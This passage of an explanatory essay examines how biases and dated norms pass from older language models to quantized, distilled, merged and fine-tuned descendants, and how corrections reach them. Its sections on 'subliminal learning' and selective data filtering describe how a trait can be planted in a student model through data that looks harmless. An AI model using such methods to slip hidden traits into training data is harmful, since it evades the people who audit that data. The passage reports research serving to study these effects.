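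Other measures moved the opposite way. When the researchers compared the probabilities of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, the original Llama gave the stereotyped one the higher probability 73.4% of the time and the 3-bit version 66.7%. The 3-bit version may have been closer to guessing rather than less biased, since it had also lost about a third of its accuracy on a general knowledge test.

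Toxicity also fell, as measured by Toxic-BERT, a classifier from 2020. The measurement of newer models therefore depends on what an older model classifies as acceptable wording.

### Averages that hide changes

Quantization, like fine-tuning, can change individual answers while leaving the totals similar. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) tested 50 quantized versions of ten chat models and found that on some tests, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased without a significant change in the average. The 21% comes from open-ended conversations judged by another model, which was unreliable on two of the four open-ended tests. But 13% to 14% of answers also switched on two multiple-choice tests that needed no judge.

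After quantization, uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones, and answers changed 4 to 6 times as often in 4-bit models as in 8-bit models. Larger models weren't consistently more stable. Bias rose by up to 18.6% for some groups and fell by up to 14.1% for others.

Ferrara compressed Qwen3.6-27B to about one bit per weight. The model still refused 98% of harmful requests and avoided stereotypes in about 97% of the ambiguous multiple-choice questions. In open-ended answers, however, an independent judge found stereotypes at nearly the same rate at 4 bits (23.8%) and one bit (26.6%). Only a smaller judge from the Qwen family found a clear rise, from 4.2% to 7.8%, although Ferrara's abstract calls increased bias the main side effect of quantization. There is stronger evidence that the multiple-choice tests missed a problem that already existed at 4 bits.

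All these studies tested chat models. For older models, Marcuzzi and colleagues cite a 2023 study of BERT and RoBERTa by Gonçalves and Strubell. It measured bias through the models' internal associations and probabilities, which often fail to predict bias in use. Evidence on quantized embedding models is harder to find, although ONNX and GGUF copies of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 are widely available.

For general use, an 8-bit copy can usually be assumed to have the same norms as the original, though Llama shows there are exceptions. A copy at 4 bits or below is better treated as a similar but distinct model. It probably keeps the original's strong defaults, including dated ones, because the model assigns them high probability. But it may give a different result for a particular applicant or comment, so anyone using it for such decisions should test the copy itself.

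### Learning from a teacher's outputs

In distillation, the old model (the teacher) can visibly pass its preferences to the new one (the student). Suppose that in "The nurse said that ... was tired", the teacher gives "she" a probability of 85%, "he" 10% and "they" 5%. Training the student on the original sentence gives it only one pronoun, perhaps "he", while training it on the teacher's probabilities pushes it towards the whole distribution, including the 85% for "she".

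Filtering the training data by topic, such as by removing sentences about nurses, may not be enough to prevent this. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a teacher that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any answer containing something other than numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, a student based on GPT-4.1 nano named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

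The effect was strong when teacher and student came from the same model, but *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that it was absent when they came from different ones.

A toy model with two weights, both 1, shows why the starting point could matter. The sum of the weights determines how often the model writes sevens, and the second weight alone determines how often it names owls. A developer makes a teacher by raising the second weight to 2, so the score for sevens rises from 2 to 3. A student that starts from the same weights and learns only to match the sevens raises both weights equally, to 1.5, so its owl score also rises from 1 to 1.5.

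In another student, the score for sevens is the first weight minus the second, and the weights start at 3 and 1. To raise the score from 2 to 3, training moves the weights to 3.5 and 0.5, and the owl score falls. Cloud and colleagues showed mathematically that, under certain conditions, a student that starts with the same weights as its teacher moves in the teacher's direction when it is trained to imitate the teacher, whatever the training data are about.

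*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation. The instruction to love owls acts like a fixed set of numbers added to the teacher's internal activations, and the student learns to add a similar set to its own.

### Attempts to replicate the effect

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was fragile. It was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one from training and in 12.9% when it was empty, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

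Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, disputes part of this. With a suitable learning rate and enough data, the trait passed to students with adapters of every size, and to students trained with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. Full fine-tuning needed far more data, and results were still improving towards a million examples. Repeating the same 10,000 examples helped less than adding new ones. The effect is more general than Nief and colleagues' title suggests, but often weak in an ordinary training run. Feng's results don't remove the dependence on matching prompts.

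The need for a shared starting model has also turned out to be less strict. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students on numbers from small open models called Pythia and OLMo. They counted how many students named the animal with a higher probability than any control student, and by how much these exceeded their matched controls:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those |
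|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models occurs but is usually small. In the Pythia experiments, the strongest cases often came after long training that also made the student models worse at ordinary text.

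Part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues drew new numbers at random, matching only those frequencies. The new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, a shared starting model gave no consistent advantage. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The training text never mentioned bears, but the teacher still gave animal words slightly higher probabilities, and removing these words from the comparison greatly reduced the effect. Learning from probabilities is closer to how developers make small models from large ones.

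Researchers have since tested traits other than animal preferences. In *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models*, a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions passed to students in seven of eight models, although the shift ranged from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. Lecture notes from MIT suggest that such training mostly amplifies tendencies a student already has. *Beyond Owls* (2026) is evidence that this explanation is incomplete, because its students learned from unrelated text to predict the outputs of a randomly generated neural network, something the original model could not do.

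None of this work tested a dated norm. The effect is also strongest when the student is made from the teacher's own base model, but it matters least for old defaults in that case because the student already has them. The student gains only what someone added to the teacher later. For a new model with a different origin, the more important route is probably the visible content of text that an old model writes, scores or keeps.

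### Old models that prepare training data

Old models can influence new ones without sharing weights, most obviously by generating their training data. A language model from 2022 generated the answers in Alpaca, the dataset that shifted other models' positions on immigration, so a developer who trains on Alpaca today is training on the views in those answers.

Old models can also choose between answers that something else has written. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a neutral student write five number lists for each request. A judge instructed to love cats then compared them. For each list, the researchers calculated:

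score = log probability with the cat instruction − log probability with a neutral one

The student was trained to prefer the highest-scoring list over the lowest-scoring one. Its preference for cats rose 5.5 points relative to a control, and reversing the labels lowered it by 7.9 points. The judge and the student were copies of the same Qwen model, so the result may not extend to an old judge and an unrelated student.

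Selecting from existing text does work across model families. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) applied a similar score to ordinary datasets of better and worse answers, and kept only the pairs that best fitted an instruction such as "answer in Spanish". Students trained on these pairs responded in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish.

This happens because many weak influences add up. Suppose each of 10,000 examples pushes a model by 0.001 towards a behaviour or away from it. If half push each way, the total is zero. If a filter keeps only the 5,000 that push towards it, the total is 5. The filter leaves the text of those examples unchanged, and none would look suspicious on its own.

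These researchers deliberately selected for one trait, whereas a filter for quality or toxicity combines many considerations, so its side effects are probably weaker, but it still has some. For example, some filters remove text to which a reference language model gives a low probability. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) found that such scores depend on the names of demographic groups themselves, not only on what a text says about them. An old reference model would also tend to give low probabilities to words that became common after its training, so this filter could remove text that would update a new model's norms.

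Real pipelines use older models in this way. To build LAION-5B, the image collection behind Stable Diffusion, LAION used CLIP to compare each image with its caption and discarded English pairs with a similarity below 0.28. Filtering removed about 90% of the candidates. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also uses CLIP to interpret prompts. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong et al., 2024) examined CLIP filtering on another large collection and found that it excluded material about LGBTQ people, older women and younger men at higher rates.

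BERT's family has had a similar role with text. For FineWeb-Edu, a dataset from 2024, Hugging Face had Llama 3 rate about 450,000 web pages for educational value. It then trained a small classifier to predict those ratings and used it to discard more than nine tenths of a huge web collection. The classifier is a new final layer on a BERT-descended embedding model from the company Snowflake. Hugging Face kept the embedding model's weights frozen, so the classifier's features came from that older lineage. The standard for a good page came from Llama 3's ratings, however, and it is unknown whether the filter favoured older norms.

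Even a modest difference in a classifier's error rates changes a new model's training data. Suppose 2% of a million harmless posts mention gay people, and an old toxicity classifier wrongly removes 15% of these but only 3% of the others. It keeps 17,000 of the 20,000 posts that mention gay people and 950,600 of the remaining 980,000. The share of posts that mention gay people falls from 2% to about 1.8%. A new model trained on the filtered posts would learn from fewer ordinary mentions of gay people, and testing the model would not reveal that an old classifier was the cause.

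### How the methods compare

| Method | What probably carries over | What may change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | defaults that all the parents share | corrections made after pretraining | a few studies of safety and bias |
| Quantization to 8 bits | nearly all defaults | a few uncertain answers | good for chat models |
| Quantization to 4 bits or fewer | strong defaults | many uncertain answers, with different effects on different groups | good that answers change, mixed on the direction |
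| Distillation from probabilities | the teacher's preferences, even between unrelated models | strength varies with the pair of models | good for small models and simple preferences |
| Distillation from generated text | views expressed in the text, and some hidden traits when the starting model is shared | hidden traits are usually weak between unrelated models | strong for shared models, limited for others |
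| Labeling or filtering data | preferences about which text to keep | depends on the new model's other data | clear in deliberate experiments, limited for real pipelines |

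## Who maintains descendants, and whether corrections reach them

Most models on Hugging Face change little after their first upload, and when a developer corrects one, the correction normally stays in that repository. Most descendants contain their own copies of the weights, so somebody has to repair each one separately. Researchers have tested some ways of making these repairs, but not on dated norms.

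### What happens after upload

Hugging Face records each saved set of edits to a repository's files as a commit. In November 2023, Castaño, Franch and colleagues collected the commits of more than 380,000 models for *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023). The median model had three commits and one author, and 71% of models had fewer than five commits. The median time between commits was 27 minutes. Typically, then, one person probably uploads the files in a single session and doesn't update them afterward.

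The researchers used an algorithm to divide the models into two groups, based on measures such as the number of commits, the time between them and the number of contributors. About 16% of models fell into the high-maintenance group, with an average of 28.7 commits, and the rest averaged 3.0. The algorithm had to produce two groups, so the 16% doesn't show how many models meet a standard of good maintenance. Commits can also be automatic, so a model can look very well maintained because a training program saves the weights after every step. One repository had 97,237 commits.

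The high-maintenance models were much more popular, with 11,390 downloads each on average, compared with 241 for the others. Multiplying by the number of models in each group gives their total downloads:

62,818 × 11,390 ≈ 716 million
319,477 × 241 ≈ 77 million

The high-maintenance group had about 90% of downloads, so neglect affects a much larger share of models than of downloads. But the algorithm didn't use the date of the last commit directly, so a popular model could count as well maintained because of work people did on it years earlier.

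### Changes to documentation and changes to weights

The 2023 study labeled only 2.5% of 2.76 million commits as purely corrective. Its examples are a repaired typo and a fixed bug in a model card's sample code, neither of which affects what a model does. The share is uncertain because the labels came from a fine-tuned DistilBERT, which correctly classified 86% of the messages the researchers checked by hand. The share may also leave out some fixes, since a message like "update pytorch_model.bin" counts as an improvement even if the new weights fix a fault.

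A follow-up study, *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024), counted edits by file. It found 224,789 edits to README files, which contain the model card, and 137,669 to pytorch_model.bin, a common name for the weights file. Even the second number probably overstates how often weights change. The settings file .gitattributes, which comes with nearly every new repository, had 381,570 edits, or about one per model, which suggests that the counts include each file's first upload. If so, many of the 137,669 edits are uploads of the original weights.

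Later changes are more often to documentation. Of the commits made more than a week after the previous one, 40% changed the user documentation. The researchers also examined about 1,200 tagged releases (versions the developer has labeled) from 127 models, and 1,044 involved documentation. Some releases do include new weights. In 27 models that the researchers compared in more detail, releases differed mainly in the values of the weights, with few changes to the architecture. But all 27 had at least five releases, so they are far from typical.

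A developer can add a warning about dated norms to a model card, but the warning only informs people who read the card. Changing the model's answers requires new weights or a filter around the model.

*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that many developers publish a new version of a model in a separate repository instead of updating the existing one. A program that loads the model from the old repository will then never receive the new version.

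The two studies by Castaño's team describe the hub roughly as it was at the end of 2023, when it had about an eighth as many models as it has now. Comparable newer figures are hard to find, but individual cases look similar, such as ModernBERT's repository, which has gone unchanged for a long time.

### Why a correction stays where it is

Suppose a developer corrects a dated default by lowering one weight in the parent model from 0.50 to 0.42. The parent has a fine-tune, a converted copy and an adapter:

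| Model | Weight before the correction | Weight after it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Fine-tune | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Converted copy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Parent with adapter | 0.50 + 0.03 = 0.53 | 0.42 + 0.03 = 0.45 |

If fine-tuning adds 0.03 to a weight of 0.50, the fine-tune's file contains only 0.53, with no record of the original value or the change. The fine-tune's page may name the parent, but no software uses that entry to fetch later changes to the parent. The same is true of merges and of models distilled from the parent.

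Unlike a full fine-tune, an adapter file contains only changes to the base model's weights, which the software adds to whatever base model it has loaded. The adapter gets a correction if the developer replaces the weights under the same repository name and the user's software downloads the new file. It doesn't if the adapter or the user's program specifies an exact revision of the base, or if the corrected model has a new name. Once someone merges an adapter into its base, the result is like any other full fine-tune and no longer gets corrections this way.

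Moving an adapter to a changed base can also cause problems. If the new base has layers of a different size, the software will usually fail to load the adapter, which makes the problem obvious. If the developer has renumbered the vocabulary, programs that still use the old list will give the model the wrong words. The adapter may also load normally but work less well, because its weights were trained to fit the old base. If the adapter was trained on data containing the dated norm, it may partly restore the default that the developer removed from the base.

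### Measuring how far a correction reaches

The reach of a correction is the corrected repositories' share of the family's downloads over some period:

reach = downloads of corrected repositories ÷ downloads of the whole family

Here is an invented family in which the developer has corrected only the parent:

| Part of the family | Repositories | Downloads a month | Corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|
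| Parent | 1 | 600,000 | yes |
| Conversions and quantized copies | 20 | 250,000 | no |
| Fine-tunes | 79 | 150,000 | no |

The reach is 600,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 60%, although only one repository in a hundred has the correction. If three accounts make the most popular conversions, with 200,000 downloads between them, and all three convert the corrected parent again, the reach rises to 80%. Converting again is fairly easy because it needs no training data and can be mostly automated. The fine-tunes are harder to correct. They average about 1,900 downloads each and may have 79 different owners, many of whom haven't opened the repository since they uploaded it.

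Real families would be harder to measure. Most models on Hugging Face don't name a parent. If half of the descendants' downloads in the example went to such models, the visible family would have 800,000 downloads and the reach would seem to be 75% instead of 60%. Some people also download an old revision of the parent. If they accounted for a tenth of its downloads, the true reach would be 54%.

Reach also leaves out copies that people downloaded before the correction and never replaced. It doesn't show which descendants needed correcting either, since a fine-tune's own training data may already have removed the default.

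### Notices and withdrawals

The mildest correction is a notice. A model card can name a newer version of the model, and Hugging Face then shows a link to it on the old model's page. The notice doesn't disrupt existing programs, but nobody sees it when a program loads the model. Visitors to a fine-tune's page may not see a notice on its parent's page either, and fine-tunes tend to have shorter model cards than their parents.

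It is unclear how many users switch models because of such a notice. The record for retracted research papers is discouraging. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, point to several studies showing that researchers kept citing papers after they were retracted, possibly because some sites hosting the papers don't show the retraction.

A developer can also withdraw a model, but other people may upload it again, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The best measurements of what happens after a withdrawal come from datasets. Peng and his co-authors studied two collections of images of people that their creators took down in April 2019, after critics objected to how they had been collected and used. Microsoft had compiled one of them, MS-Celeb-1M, from photos of faces on the web. The other, DukeMTMC, came from cameras on Duke University's campus.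 The researchers read a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or its derivatives, and looked for copies online:

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | none found |

The sample was a fifth of the papers, so the full totals for 2020 would be roughly 270 and 365 uses. They could well be higher, because the researchers knew their list of derivatives was incomplete.

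DukeMTMC's creators had withdrawn the dataset, but by 2020 researchers were almost all using its derivatives. Derivatives accounted for 72 of the 73 uses, and DukeMTMC-ReID alone accounted for 63. These counts show that taking down the original leaves a lot of use untouched, though use might have been higher without the withdrawals.

Part of the problem was that neither dataset's creators clearly told people to stop using it, according to Peng and colleagues. Microsoft told a newspaper that "the research challenge is over", and a creator of DukeMTMC apologized for breaking the university's ethics rules, but not through the dataset's official channels. The licences disappeared with the original pages, so people with copies could no longer easily check the terms.

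*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) examined six datasets that their creators had withdrawn or altered, including MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images. An earlier version of the paper, with Frances Corry as first author, called datasets that stay in circulation after withdrawal "zombie datasets". Somebody uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to a file-sharing site less than two months after Microsoft removed it. The creators of Tiny Images, which contained slurs and offensive pictures, did ask people to stop using it and delete their copies. The request wasn't enough to stop it from circulating widely, and two popular datasets derived from it, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, remained in active use.

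A model's withdrawal is harder to miss than a dataset's, because programs that load the model by name can stop working, though their owners may switch to a re-uploaded copy. The datasets' creators mostly withdrew them over consent, privacy or offensive content, and people might take even less notice of a withdrawal over norms that are merely out of date.

### Retraining and adding a weight difference

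A more thorough repair is to train the model again. The parent model's developer can fine-tune it on text that reflects current norms. Developers of models fine-tuned from it can then repeat their own training on the corrected parent, if they still have the data. Experiments have shown that fine-tuning can replace a default that the new data address directly, but those experiments didn't involve dated norms.

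It might be possible to correct a fine-tune without repeating its training. In the example with the weight of 0.50, the correction was a change of −0.08. Adding −0.08 to the fine-tune's 0.53 gives 0.45, the same value as the corrected parent with the adapter. Anyone with both versions of the parent can calculate this difference for every weight and add it to a fine-tune, without seeing the fine-tune's training data. The arithmetic is the same as for task vectors, except that the difference is added to a relative of the model it came from.

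Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested a closely related idea. They took the change that fine-tuning had made to one version of a model and added it to another version that hadn't had this training. For Llama 3.0 and 3.1, with eight billion parameters each, the scores were:

| Model | Competition maths | Following instructions | Graduate-level science |
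|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 base | 17.3 | 34.5 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3.0 base + change from 3.1 | 44.7 | 76.6 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct (Meta's own fine-tune) | 28.8 | 76.6 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 19.3 | 36.4 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3.1 base + change from 3.0 | 29.9 | 83.3 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (Meta's own fine-tune) | 50.3 | 80.5 | 31.3 |

Adding the fine-tuning change made both base models much better at following instructions without further training. Maths scores depended mostly on which model the change came from. The newer base with the older change scored 29.9, close to the older Instruct model's 28.8 and far below the newer Instruct model's 50.3. If normative defaults work the same way, a developer who saves money by adding an old fine-tuning change to a new base could bring old norms into the new model.

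Lin and colleagues also transferred fine-tunes for particular languages to a newer model. They trained Llama 3.0 Instruct on about 17,000 Turkish examples and added the resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct, whose score on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7% to 43.2%. A similar transfer raised the score for Malagasy from 27.6% to 32.3%, but slightly lowered the score for Sinhala, where the newer model was already better than the older fine-tune.

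The method works badly when the two models are too different. The researchers took five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned each on the same maths problems, and added the resulting changes from one checkpoint to another. The last checkpoint scored 65.5% on a test of school maths before fine-tuning. Adding the change from the checkpoint just before it raised the score to 77.1%, slightly higher than fine-tuning the last checkpoint directly (75.5%). Adding the change from the earliest checkpoint cut the score to 19.6%. Fine-tuning that model further raised its score to 78.6%, but this requires training data, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

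Using an old adapter on an updated base also adds an old change to new weights. The same results therefore suggest that a small correction to the base will probably do the adapter little harm, while much more pretraining could make it useless.

Most fine-tunes on Hugging Face are a step or two from their base, so a correction to the parent might transfer to many of them. It couldn't be applied directly to a fine-tune with a different architecture. A quantized copy would normally need to be converted again from the corrected model, because a small correction can be smaller than the gap between the values the copy can store. Somebody would still have to test each repaired model, since the fine-tune may depend on the weights that the correction changes.

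Lin and colleagues did not measure bias or values. The closest evidence comes from the task-vector experiments that made specialist models safer and GPT-2 less toxic. Those results make it plausible that adding a weight difference to a parent model's fine-tunes could correct a dated norm in them. A fairly small experiment could test this directly. Researchers could correct one default in an old model, such as the spelling "Kiev", add the resulting weight difference to twenty of its published fine-tunes, and check both the spelling and each model's performance on its own task.

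### The case against silent corrections

Suppose a research team publishes results from an old model in March, and the developer replaces the weights in June without announcing it. A second team that repeats the experiment in September may get different results and not know why. A company that tested the model before using it to sort job applications would have a similar problem, because its tests would no longer apply to the model it was running.

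Users can protect themselves by requesting an exact revision, but they then miss any corrections. If maintainers announce each change and give every version its own label, users can compare the old and new versions before they switch. This doesn't help where nobody is responsible for making the comparison.

Castaño and colleagues (2023) suggest a "long-term support" label, like those used for operating systems, for models whose developers commit to regular updates without disruptive changes. A developer updating a model's norms under this label would have to decide which changes count as disruptive, since a correction that doesn't change any answers is pointless.

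Keeping the uncorrected version available also helps people who want to know how a system treated them in 2021, since they need the model it used then. Luccioni and colleagues propose something similar for WordNet, a database of English words begun in the 1980s that includes "washwoman" but not "smartphone". The old version could remain available for historical research, while current systems use a newer one derived from it.

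Someone must also decide which norm is current, and the answer can change a lot, as it did for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photos released in 2007 for testing face recognition. Its creators originally emphasized its diversity because earlier collections consisted mostly of laboratory pictures. In 2019 a disclaimer on its website warned that many demographic groups were poorly represented. The photos were the same, but people had come to expect something else from a diverse dataset. Peng and colleagues contrast this with ImageNet, whose labels included slurs that they think people would already have found offensive when it came out in 2009. Its creators removed the slurs only a decade later. In the terms used for models, the change in how people judged Labeled Faces in the Wild is closer to staleness, while the ImageNet slurs are bias.

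A correction for bias of the second kind is easier to defend for every descendant than a correction for a norm that has changed only in some places, which may not suit the whole family. A parent's fine-tunes may serve newspaper readers in London, schools in Lagos and an archive of letters from the 1950s, and a form of address that is now standard for one of these could be wrong for another. But leaving the old default in place is also a decision. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) argues similarly that taking no position on a dataset's ethical questions is still taking one.

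Under the framework from Luccioni and colleagues, creators would give their reasons for withdrawing a dataset and let people appeal. A model's developer could do the same with a correction, by publishing the weight difference as a separate file and describing the norm behind it. The owners of fine-tunes could then test the correction and decide whether to apply it. But most would probably ignore it, and their models would keep the old default.
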